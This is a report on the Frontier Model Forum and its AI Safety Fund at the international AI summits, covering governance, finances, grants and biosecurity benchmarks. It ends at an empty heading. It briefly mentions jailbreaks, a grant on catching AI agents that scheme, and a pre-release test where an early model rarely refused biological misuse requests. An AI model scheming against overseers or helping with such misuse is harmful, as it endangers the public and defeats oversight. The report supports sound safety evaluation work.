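# The Frontier Model Forum and the AI Safety Fund at the international AI summits

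## The AI summits and how to tell whether an industry body mattered at them

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable AI models. In October 2023, a week before the first AI summit, the four companies and several philanthropic donors announced the AI Safety Fund (the Fund), which pays for outside safety research. The Fund is worth more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

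That summit, at Bletchley Park in England, was the first in a series of government-hosted meetings on AI, followed by Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. Companies have attended these meetings alongside ministers and made public promises. The Forum's founders could approach the governments through the Forum or individually, and it is far from obvious that using the Forum added anything.

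### Frontier models, and why governments began to meet about them

A frontier model, also called frontier AI, is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones. General-purpose models differ from narrow AI, which does one task or a small set of tasks. The standard rises as the technology advances, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is.

Published definitions of a frontier model differ on whether existing models count. In the joint announcement of July 2023, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the four founders defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excludes every model already on the market. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, from September 2023, includes the leading products of the day by defining them as models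 that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Forum now uses a looser rule for admitting members. According to its *Our mission* page, a general-purpose model qualifies if it outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum intends this rule to admit firms that trail the leader by some months, because it wants more contributors than a strict reading would allow.

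Governments took up the subject in 2023 because the success of ChatGPT, released in 2022, had sparked what The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) calls a gold rush. Companies put billions of dollars into their own models, while critics and governments warned of fake news and "deepfake" videos aimed at voters. The British hosts chose a narrower focus in their introduction to the summit, which singles out misuse, such as a model helping someone mount a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It leaves misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international and domestic processes. The reason for acting quickly was that companies might soon release models many times more powerful, with capabilities that even their builders could not always predict.

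The governments at Bletchley accepted most of this. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. They also had a practical reason to invite the developers, because few others could tell them what next year's models could do. The firms would probably have been invited for this reason even without a joint body.

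### The summits so far, and Geneva

The summits have moved away from AI safety since Bletchley. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 15 references to "AI safety" in the governments' texts at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The numbers of endorsing countries below also come from this paper, but two of them are inconsistent. It counts nine countries for Seoul but names ten, and it gives both 57 and 58 for Paris.

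| Summit | Host and date | Theme | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | United Kingdom, 1–2 November 2023 | Safety risks of frontier AI | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU; a testing plan with companies; the UK AI Safety Institute |
| Seoul | South Korea and the United Kingdom, 21–22 May 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Declaration by ten countries and the EU; safety commitments by 16 companies |
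| Paris | France, 10–11 February 2025 | "Action": public interest, sustainability, access | Statement by 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US or the UK; a public interest AI platform |
| New Delhi | India, February 2026 | "Impact": people, planet, progress | Declaration by 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund; commitments by 13 companies; investment announcements |
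| Geneva (planned) | Switzerland, 21–22 June 2027 | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | None yet |

The New Delhi figure grew after the summit. Two days after the declaration appeared, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put it at 88 countries and international organisations.

Geneva is scheduled to host the 2027 summit. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the dates and the venue, the Palexpo exhibition centre, and on 25 November 2026 the Swiss parliamentarian Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, still referred to a summit in June. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Switzerland expects to spend about 6 million Swiss francs on the main event and promises, in the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic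 direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), that sponsors' money will not affect the agenda or the political outcomes.

### Declarations, commitments, institutions

Summits produce three kinds of outcome, and companies play a different role in each. A declaration is a statement by governments that is not legally binding. Companies do not sign it, so they can shape the text only through somebody else. A voluntary commitment is a company's public pledge, which no law enforces. The company writes the pledge, or can at least refuse to sign it. The third kind is a new institution or new funding, such as a testing institute, a research programme or a fund. Companies can contribute staff, money or access to models, or they can be the ones inspected.

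The Bletchley summit produced a declaration by governments, an agreement by companies to support independent testing of their next models, and the launch of the AI Safety Institute, a state body that would do such testing. A minister reported all three a week later in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Paris summit added a platform and incubator for public interest AI, as Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* reported.

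Some results don't fit the scheme well. The companies' undertaking on testing at Bletchley is part of a text that also covers governments, and the British chair issued that text on everyone's behalf. In New Delhi, the largest figure by far was the more than $200 billion in expected investment that India's electronics minister cited. This is money, but most of it is for data centres and other business ventures, so it is weak evidence of who shaped the rules for AI. The Fund is new money, and companies and donors created it just before a summit, but no government had to agree to it.

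### Two channels

In the collective channel, firms seek influence through a body that speaks or works for several of them. For the Forum, this could mean a seat at a summit, a shared definition that officials adopt, or a testing method that members develop together and give to governments. In the individual channel, one firm seeks influence in its own name, through meetings, lobbying, pledges or proposals. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already used this channel in May 2023, two months before the Forum's launch, when they met the British prime minister to discuss regulation (UKTN, 2023).

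People disagreed from the first day about what sort of body the Forum was. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, described it as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby", while the Forum says it "does not engage in lobbying". They may each be partly right, because a body can influence the language ministers use without asking them for votes. The founders did want influence, writing in July 2023 that they hoped to "feed into" government and multilateral initiatives such as the G7's work on AI.

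So the question is whether the firms got more at the summits by acting together than each would have got alone. Showing that the Forum was busy, or that the firms did well, does not answer it.

### Four tests

**Attendance** is the easiest to check. The official list for Bletchley, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the Forum among 40 industry and related organisations. The hosts had planned for only around 100 participants, so an invitation meant that they thought the Forum worth including. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the Forum again, among 18 names on the industry side. But all four founding firms were also on both lists, and the lists don't show who spoke or whether the Forum's representative said anything that the firms' own people did not.

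A **signature** shows who made a public promise and can be held to it. The testing statement from Bletchley, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), names Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. It does not name the Forum, but the Forum has no model of its own to submit for testing, so its absence is only weak evidence that it did not matter at the summit. A signature does not prove influence either, because a firm may sign because it wrote the pledge or because staying out would have looked bad. Lists of signatories also change after a summit. The UK was still adding organisations to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025.

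**Wording** is a test of whose language ended up in the text. It comes closest to measuring influence over ideas, and the definition of frontier AI is a good example. The Forum's founders published theirs in July 2023. The British definition followed two months later with the same structure, describing models that can perform "a wide variety of tasks" and comparing them with the capabilities "present" in the "most advanced" models. In November nearly the same British sentence went into the Bletchley Declaration. The order of events fits a borrowing from the Forum, and the UK wrote that it had built on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors", though it named none of them. But one of the four firms alone could have supplied the phrase, or everyone could have taken it from a common source. The British also changed the part that mattered, from "exceed" to "match or exceed".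 Similar wording is a reason to look for a link, but it doesn't establish one or show which channel carried the words.

**Follow-up** means checking whether a summit's promises changed anything and who did the work. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) recounts a Politico report from the spring after Bletchley that three of four major developers had not yet given the UK institute the early access they had agreed to. If the Forum wrote the methods or paid for the research that a pledge required, it made a real contribution, though it may have been carrying out a plan that others had shaped. It can also be hard to tell whether a contribution came from a summit. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* ties the Fund to a pledge that Forum members had made at the White House earlier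 that year, although the Fund's timing, a week before Bletchley, suggests a gift to the summit.

Of the four, wording and follow-up deserve more weight than attendance and signature. They are also harder to document.

### Private drafts and parallel efforts

Most of the bargaining over a summit text happens before the summit, out of public view. Nine days before Bletchley opened, Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) complained that the public could not find out who was coming or what policy results to expect. The UK government published the guest list on 31 October, one day before the summit. It disclosed that its representatives had been in talks with "a number of leading frontier AI organisations" since September, and wrote that its five objectives "build upon initial stakeholder consultation", but it did not say whose advice it took.

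EU documents give a rare view of when summit declarations are settled. Member states finished voting on the Paris statement on the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the summit began, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). By the time the summit opened, it was too late, or nearly too late, to change the text. Before the New Delhi summit, EU delegations received a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), with a notice restricting it to "a specific community of recipients" and a blank for the number of countries. Comparing such a draft with the final version shows what changed, but finding out who asked for the change would also require the earlier drafts and the comments on them. Failing to find signs of the Forum's influence on a declaration is therefore weak evidence that it had none.

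Even with better records, it would be hard to separate the Forum's influence from that of its member firms, because the firms often seek the same thing through the Forum and on their own. Independent, standardised testing of models was among the Forum's stated aims in July 2023. In November, governments and companies agreed on a plan for safety testing, and all four of the Forum's founders took part in their own names. The Forum may have helped bring about that agreement, or the firms may have needed no help, and the result would look the same in either case.

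Two kinds of evidence can separate the Forum's influence from that of its members acting individually. One is a contribution that only a joint body could make, such as a method that no member had published alone and that later appears in a government's text. The other is a comparison with firms outside the Forum. Before Bletchley, the UK encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies, and seven did: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Inflection and Meta were not founding members of the Forum, but they published their policies as the founders did.

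## How the Forum was founded, governed and paid for

The four founders launched the Forum on 26 July 2023, days after making voluntary commitments on AI safety at the White House. Confino noted on the day of the launch that Amazon, Meta and the startup Inflection had made commitments there too. So the Forum began without three of the seven companies that the US government had just treated as leading developers.

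The joint announcement, which Anthropic (2023) also published, gave the Forum four aims. The Forum would advance safety research, identify best practices for building and releasing frontier models, share knowledge about risks with governments and academics, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. For the first year, the founders planned a public library of tests and benchmarks. They also wanted secure ways for companies and governments to share information about risks, modelled on cybersecurity, where someone who finds a flaw first tells the people who can fix it.

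The founders hoped to support the work of the G7, the OECD and the US-EU Trade and Technology Council. Their announcement did not mention the British summit, then three months away. They may have had it in mind, but nothing in the announcement suggests that they created the Forum for the summits.

By September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum listed only three aims on its website, and the one about climate change and cancer was gone. It now concentrates on severe dangers such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The change left it with little to offer on public benefit just before the Paris summit, where the hosts made public benefit a main theme. The planned public library has not appeared, at least under that name. As of September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, many of them about how to classify tests,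 set risk thresholds or secure a model. They are guidance for people who design tests. The Forum has left most test-building to others, including researchers whom the Fund pays.

### Who can join

In July 2023 the founders set three conditions for new members. A company had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to the models' safety, and be willing to take part in joint work. These conditions were loose enough for the founders to admit or refuse almost any company.

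The conditions on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, as it stood in June 2025, are more exact:

- The company must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or to deploy them at scale.
- It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks.
- It must show that its safety reviews cover a model's whole life and can delay or suspend a release.
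- It must support outside research, including evaluations by third parties.
- It must take part in the Forum's workshops and help pay for its work for at least three years.

The last condition gives the Forum a fairly predictable income, and it means a company can't join for one summit and then leave without breaking its word. The condition on safety reviews is weaker than it may seem, because a company only has to show that a review could stop a release, even if none ever has.

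Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. According to the Forum, they had to show that they were building towards frontier models or deploying them, and that they had a record of including safety measures in development. Its announcement does not mention the summit, and the timing may be a coincidence. In a progress update that August, the Forum said that all its members had signed the pledges made in Seoul.

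The two companies had taken their main public steps on safety before they joined the Forum, including the safety policies and the testing statement of autumn 2023, so the Forum did not bring them into safety work. Membership may have made their later work more similar.

Growing from four members to six lets the Forum claim to speak for more of the industry, but it may also limit what the Forum can say on questions like open release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented Meta's membership as a continuation of its work on a "safer and open AI ecosystem". At the time, Meta gave away the weights of its leading models, the numbers needed to run or modify them, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept theirs private.

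### Who is in and who is out in late 2026

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, appeared before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) contains the most recent full list of the Forum's six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

A later release raises a small doubt about whether Meta is still a member. In autumn 2026 the Forum published a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Its announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, quotes executives from the other five firms but nobody from Meta. This alone doesn't show that Meta has left, since a company can sit out one project or fail to approve a quotation in time. The Forum has announced no departure, so six is still the best count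 of its members.

All six are American companies, and the Forum had no member headquartered in South Korea, France or India when those countries hosted their summits. Mistral, the leading French developer, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Bletchley testing statement but are not members. Inflection took part in the White House commitments of 2023 but never joined the Forum.

Governments have not used Forum membership to decide which companies to deal with. In September 2026 President Trump met AI executives, and their companies signed a four-point safety plan on matters such as independent audits. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Nvidia and xAI are not Forum members, and Duball does not list Amazon or Microsoft, which are.

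### The board and the staff

The Forum is a company under Delaware law, and its members control it. According to its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which the website Siviq reproduces, the Forum has one class of voting members, and each member appoints one director. The Forum also stated that the board's decisions need no one else's approval.

Here is the board in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*:

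| Member firm | Director | Position at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
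| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six board members have policy or global affairs in their titles, and none has a title that suggests running a research team. Such a board would be odd for a technical institute but suits a body that deals with governments. The Forum does draw on safety and security specialists from the firms to write its briefs, and its working group on biological risks also includes outside experts.

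The Forum counted four of its five voting directors as "independent" on its tax return, which on that form means roughly that the organisation does not pay them or do certain kinds of business with them. These four represented the founding firms. The fifth was Meserole, whom the return lists as both a director and the executive director. The company directors worked for the Forum about one hour a week, without pay from it, so the staff must do nearly all the daily work.

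Meserole started in October 2023, and the Forum hired its first employee under him in March 2024. He was therefore the only person on its payroll at the Bletchley summit in early November 2023, and had been in the job for a month at most. He could attend and meet people, but he could hardly have produced a testing method or negotiated a text in that time. Anything of substance that the Forum brought to Bletchley must have come largely from the firms' employees.

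### The missing advisory board

The founders had planned to give outsiders a role through an advisory board. In July 2023 they promised to set one up within months, with members from diverse backgrounds, to help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities. They repeated the promise in October when they announced Meserole's appointment. In December, Meserole wrote in the Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023) that the Forum would announce the board in 2024.

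The Forum seems never to have set up the advisory board it promised at its launch. In May 2024 it was still promising the board "over the coming months" on its *Our purpose* page, in the same words it had used at the launch. That September its website described plans for a "global advisory board" with leaders from academia and civil society, but no longer gave a date. Two years later the Forum had removed the sentence. The annual report doesn't mention an advisory board, and the Forum's dated news list contains no announcement of one. A board could exist privately, but a secret one would do little for the Forum's credibility, and the simplest explanation is that the Forum dropped the idea.

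Officials who listen to the Forum at the summits hear from a body in which six companies hold all the seats they are entitled to fill and nobody from outside has a formal say over strategy. Outside experts attend its workshops, and regular meetings with biosafety specialists informed three of its briefs. These experts can improve a brief, but the Forum has no obligation to listen if they think it is working on the wrong problem. An advisory board with respected members would have given governments a reason to treat the Forum as more than its members' joint voice, which no single firm could have offered them.

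### Dues and spending

Members' fees fund the Forum. According to its annual report, operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The first figure matches the Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which shows $2,000,000 in membership dues and about $1,000 in other income.

Neither document gives the amount that each firm pays. The totals would fit a flat fee of $500,000, paid by four founders in the first year and six members in the second. The return also shows that the Forum was owed exactly $500,000 at the end of June 2024, which could be one firm's late fee. If this guess is right, membership would be expensive for small firms but a trivial expense for Google or Microsoft.

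In its first year the Forum spent only about half of what it took in: $1,026,420. The largest items were these:

| Item, July 2023 to June 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay, payroll taxes and staff benefits | $401,888 |
| Legal fees | $202,278 |
| Advertising | $165,105 |
| Other outside services, except accounting | $77,864 |
| Travel | $73,882 |
| Office space | $35,109 |

The Bletchley and Seoul summits both fell in this year, and the Forum spent less than $75,000 on all its travel, including to the summits. Legal fees and advertising together made up more than a third of its spending. The return doesn't explain what the advertising was for. High legal costs are unsurprising for a new organisation, and the Forum wrote that it had spent the year developing its governing documents and policies. It made no grants, because another organisation was then running the Fund.

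The annual report divides the spending differently. In 2024, 55% went to programmes, meaning the Forum's safety work, 42% to administration and 3% to development. In 2025 the shares were 61%, 35% and 4%. The 2024 programme share comes to about $565,000 of the total on the tax return. The report gives no spending total for 2025, but if spending equalled revenue, programmes received about $1.8 million.

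That can pay for a small team that organises workshops and writes reports, but not for much research or for permanent representatives in several capitals. The specialists member firms lend to the working groups are probably worth more than the dues, but they don't appear in the accounts.

### Is it a lobby?

On launch day, Confino suggested that the Forum might be the first true AI lobby, relying partly on Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School who has written a book on lobbying. Fagan thought any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. In his view, people who visit a policymaker's office represent their supporters, who in a company's case are its shareholders. He still expected lawmakers to use the Forum, but cautiously, because companies know how their models work and regulators will always be behind. He thought policymakers were responsible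 for preventing undue influence.

The Forum wrote in its August 2024 progress update that its goal is "to inform and educate, not to lobby", and Meserole told Congress that the Forum has a policy against lobbying. This policy is voluntary, because the Forum is registered for tax purposes as a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, which may lobby.

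The tax return gives the Forum limited support. The Forum answered yes when asked whether it had made only in-house lobbying expenditures of $2,000 or less. That answer is compatible with spending nothing, and it rules out a paid campaign in that year. But the tax rules mainly cover attempts to influence legislation, elections and the most senior federal officials. They probably would not cover a conversation with a British civil servant about the wording of a non-binding declaration, or a technical brief that ministers later borrow from.

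On Fagan's definition, the Forum does lobby. By September 2026 it had published five formal comments to US agencies, on subjects from the misuse of models to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and one testimony to Congress. The comments were meant to influence what the agencies did, although the agencies had invited them and many organisations that nobody would call lobbies respond to such invitations. None of these submissions went to a government that was hosting a summit, although the Forum may have sent some privately.

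Meserole's testimony of June 2026 came close to policy advocacy. He wrote that he would refrain from advocating specific policy measures, then set out priorities for policymakers. He said they should build on existing channels for sharing information about AI threats, including the Forum's own, rather than create entirely new ones. He also wanted them to clarify what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export control law, and when the public may see information that companies give the government voluntarily. Finally, he called for action on "adversarial distillation", in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without its developer's permission. There are good safety reasons for this, since the copy gains the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards, but it would also protect the member firms' most valuable products from cheap imitation.

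The Forum is better suited to producing shared definitions and methods, and getting officials to use them, than to lobbying for legislation. None of the work described above involves asking for votes on a bill. The Forum's budget is small, and its directors come from six rival firms that would have to agree on what to ask for. Each firm can pursue laws through its own policy department without having to compromise with competitors.

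Both channels were used at the June hearing, where Sandra Joyce, a Google vice president, sat on the same panel as Meserole. In Hendrix's (2026) transcript, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, Joyce described Google's threat research and its four-step method for defending computer systems, and offered the company as a partner. Meserole described an industry-wide trend and asked for guidance on antitrust, which matters most to companies that want to work together.

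## The AI Safety Fund: money, grants and results

The Forum's founders announced the AI Safety Fund on 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit opened. Besides the fund, the Forum had little to bring to the summit except a short paper on red teaming, which means attacking a model to find out what harm it can do.

### Who gave the money

The four firms published the announcement jointly. OpenAI's version, *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), names eight donors: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It puts the total at over $10 million but does not give each donor's share, and neither do the Forum's later accounts. According to a footnote, the Packard Foundation intended to contribute but had not yet formally committed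 any money, so the total may have included a donation that was only planned.

It is hard to judge how generous the firms were without knowing how much each donor gave. If all eight donors gave the same amount, each firm paid about $1.25 million. If the philanthropists gave most of the money, the firms paid much less and still got the credit for starting the Fund.

The donors expected others to join them. As of August 2026, though, the Frontier Model Forum listed the same supporters as in 2023, except that Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, had replaced Eric Schmidt. Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum in 2024, were not listed.

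### Grants under an outside administrator

The donors appointed the Meridian Institute, a non-profit, to run the Fund with the help of an advisory committee. The committee was to include independent experts, people with experience of grantmaking and experts from AI companies. These companies may therefore have had some say over the grants from the start, although the announcement does not explain how much weight the committee's advice would carry.

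The donors also promised a call for proposals within a few months, but the first grants came in April 2024 without an open competition. Meridian said in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* that the money would go to "solicited grantees", meaning researchers whom the Fund had approached. This was probably quicker than a competition, and it let the Fund begin making grants a month before the Seoul summit. But researchers whom the Fund did not know or did not like had no chance to apply.

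The Fund would pay only for research on models that were already deployed. This is a practical limit, since outsiders rarely get access to unreleased models. It also kept the Fund's researchers away from the question of how to test models before release, which governments and companies had taken up at Bletchley.

The open competition began on 18 November 2024, more than a year after the announcement. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for cybersecurity proposals, limited projects to one year and $600,000. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy, explain how they would handle sensitive findings, and make their results openly available unless that would be dangerous. The call linked to the Forum's definition of a frontier model, so the Forum helped determine what counted as relevant research even while Meridian was in charge. But Meridian promised that the Fund was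 "independent of its funders" and that applicants who criticised the donors could still win grants.

### The Forum takes over

Proposals were due on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. In June, before the winners were announced, Meridian disclosed that it was closing, and the Forum took over the Fund. The Fund had advertised its independence from frontier AI developers months earlier, but its notice about the change praised the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers". An unofficial copy of the Fund's website preserves the notice.

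The Forum made the awards in November 2025 and named the recipients on 11 December, almost 11 months after the deadline. By comparison, the Astralis Foundation told applicants to its autumn 2026 call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, to expect a final decision within eight weeks. That call offered about $10 million, nearly the size of the whole Fund. Meridian's closure explains part of the Forum's delay, but more than four months had already passed since the deadline when Meridian announced it was closing.

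Here are the recipients, with the subjects of their projects taken from the titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*:

| Recipient | Project |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Catching AI agents that scheme, by watching their behaviour from outside |
| California Institute of Technology | An AI tool for detecting biological threats that involve protein mimics |
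| Institute for Decentralized AI (Cosmos Institute) | Overseeing large networks of AI agents without a central controller |
| Faculty AI | Automating red teaming in biosecurity |
| FAR.AI | Measuring what the title calls the "safety-adversary gap" in language models |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments |
| Morgan State University | Comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI |
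| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark, and a study of how much AI helps people, on "ICS" (probably industrial control systems) |
| SecureBio | Testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that might lead to harm on a large scale |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions arise and regulate behaviour in groups of language models |

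The Forum chose these 11 projects from more than 100 proposals. It did not disclose who reviewed them, though Meridian may have done much of the work before it closed. In its announcement, the Forum mentions requests for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content such as faked images, but none of the 11 titles is obviously about synthetic content. Meridian had originally planned more grants, hoping to fund eight to ten projects in biosecurity and cybersecurity alone.

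### Adding up the grants

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* gives the totals for both rounds. The averages and times below follow from them.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $4 million | more than $5.2 million |
| Grants | 12 | 11 |
| Average grant | about $333,000 | about $473,000 |
| Time from the Fund's announcement to the awards | about 6 months | about 2 years |

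Together, the two rounds come to a little over $9.2 million, or about $400,000 per grant. In the same report, however, the Forum says it has "allocated more than $10m" through the Fund and gives the Fund's size as $12 million. The grants are therefore about $0.8 million less than the amount allocated and about $2.8 million less than the Fund's size.

Meridian's costs for running the grant programme over two years probably account for some of this, and some of the money is still unspent. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow research projects on "urgent bottlenecks", but it does not state how much is left, and by August 2026 it had announced no third round. Later donations or cautious rounding in 2023 could explain the difference between the $12 million and that year's figure of "over $10 million".

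### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Fund's best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well an AI model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory. SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, developed the test. Virology is dual-use, meaning that the same skills can be used to make vaccines or to cause harm. Older tests mostly covered textbook facts, but SecureBio wanted to measure the practical knowledge scientists usually pick up from colleagues, such as how to work out why an experiment failed.

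*AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes SecureBio's method. SecureBio recruited virologists with an average of almost six years' research experience, and 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, along with a small amount of material that it considered too hazardous. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

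In the recommended format, each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and none of the others. A question with five statements has 32 possible combinations, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

For a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions from the areas they considered their specialities. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that they averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet. This seems low for experts in their own field. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer represents the consensus of several virologists, which individuals were worse at identifying than expected. Models are trained on the work of the whole field, which may be why they do better. The comparison is therefore a little unfair to humans, who would ask each other in a real laboratory.

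| Who answered | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | Original, questions in their specialities | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | Original, all questions | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Original, all questions | 37.6% |
| OpenAI's o3 | Original, all questions | 43.8% |
| An unreleased OpenAI model | Original, all questions | 52.0% |
| Expert virologists | Revised in July 2026, text only | 21.1% |
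| Beam | Revised in July 2026, text only | 52% |
| GLM-5.2 | Revised in July 2026, text only | 56.4% |

In the first results, o3 beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. The unreleased model in the table beat all of them, and the only other model SecureBio had seen do that was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Earlier progress had also been fast. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the best score on the text-only questions had more than quadrupled.

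The last three scores in the table come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the American company Reflection published with its first open model. Reflection used only the 107 of the revised test's 279 questions that need no images, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Even so, models whose weights anyone can download now score more than twice as high as experts. Neither Reflection nor the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2 is a member of the Forum. A member firm can respond to a worrying score by restricting who may use its own model, but it can do nothing about these open models.

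No model has scored close to 100%, and a perfect score may not be desirable. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and the models may be right in some of those cases.

SecureBio also found that the first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, two months before the Fund made its first grants. The public learned only in 2025 that a model had done so. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* cites this as a reason for more rigorous testing before release, which the Fund's rule about deployed models excluded.

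A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because the questions cover methods that scientists use every day, and answering a question is easier than doing the work. To find out whether AI helps novices in practice, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, have funded a large laboratory study outside the Fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the study compares novices who have an AI model with novices who have only the internet. Independent experts in biosafety and national security will decide whether and when the Forum can publish the results.

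According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, all the frontier labs, including xAI, had cited its tests by the end of 2025 in their risk frameworks or in model cards, the documents that companies publish with a new model. Members of Congress and witnesses had also discussed the VCT at a US House committee hearing.

SecureBio now also tests models before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how an early version of OpenAI's newest model rarely refused requests in one misuse test when its separate biological filters were off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every time. The Fund's donors had this kind of outside check in mind in 2023, although nothing in the report suggests that the Fund paid for it.

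The Fund can't take all the credit for the VCT either. SecureBio published the test with the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy paid $37,000 for a later study of how experts perform on it as a group, according to its *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*. The Forum has not disclosed how much the Fund contributed. If the amount was near the first-round average, any of the four firms could easily have paid it alone. A joint fund may still have helped, because companies are probably more willing to use a test that doesn't belong to a rival.

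### The bacterial biothreat benchmark

Nemesys Insights, a research company, used its first grant to build a set of about 1,000 prompts on biological threats from bacteria. While the VCT checks whether a model answers technical questions correctly, Nemesys wanted to measure how much a model would help an attacker compared with ordinary sources such as a search engine, and at which stage of an attack. Developers could then put their safeguards where they matter most.

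The work was largely complete by June 2025, but the Forum held back the prompts and the papers until experts had reviewed whether publishing them would be dangerous. In December, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) described a trial in which 15 experts rated one openly available model's answers to 1,010 prompts. The researchers did not name the model, because it refused so few requests that identifying it might have helped people seeking to do harm. In their view, the trial showed that the method works.

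It is harder to tell whether anyone else has used the framework. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out biological research, calls it an important step towards realistic threat scenarios, but criticises it for concentrating on separate tasks and lacking a scale for how serious a misuse attempt has become. The study uses an older test as its own standard of comparison. The need for expert raters will probably slow adoption too. Testing each new model on the bacterial benchmark takes many hours of their time, whereas a computer can mark the VCT in its strict format.

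### Small beside public and private money

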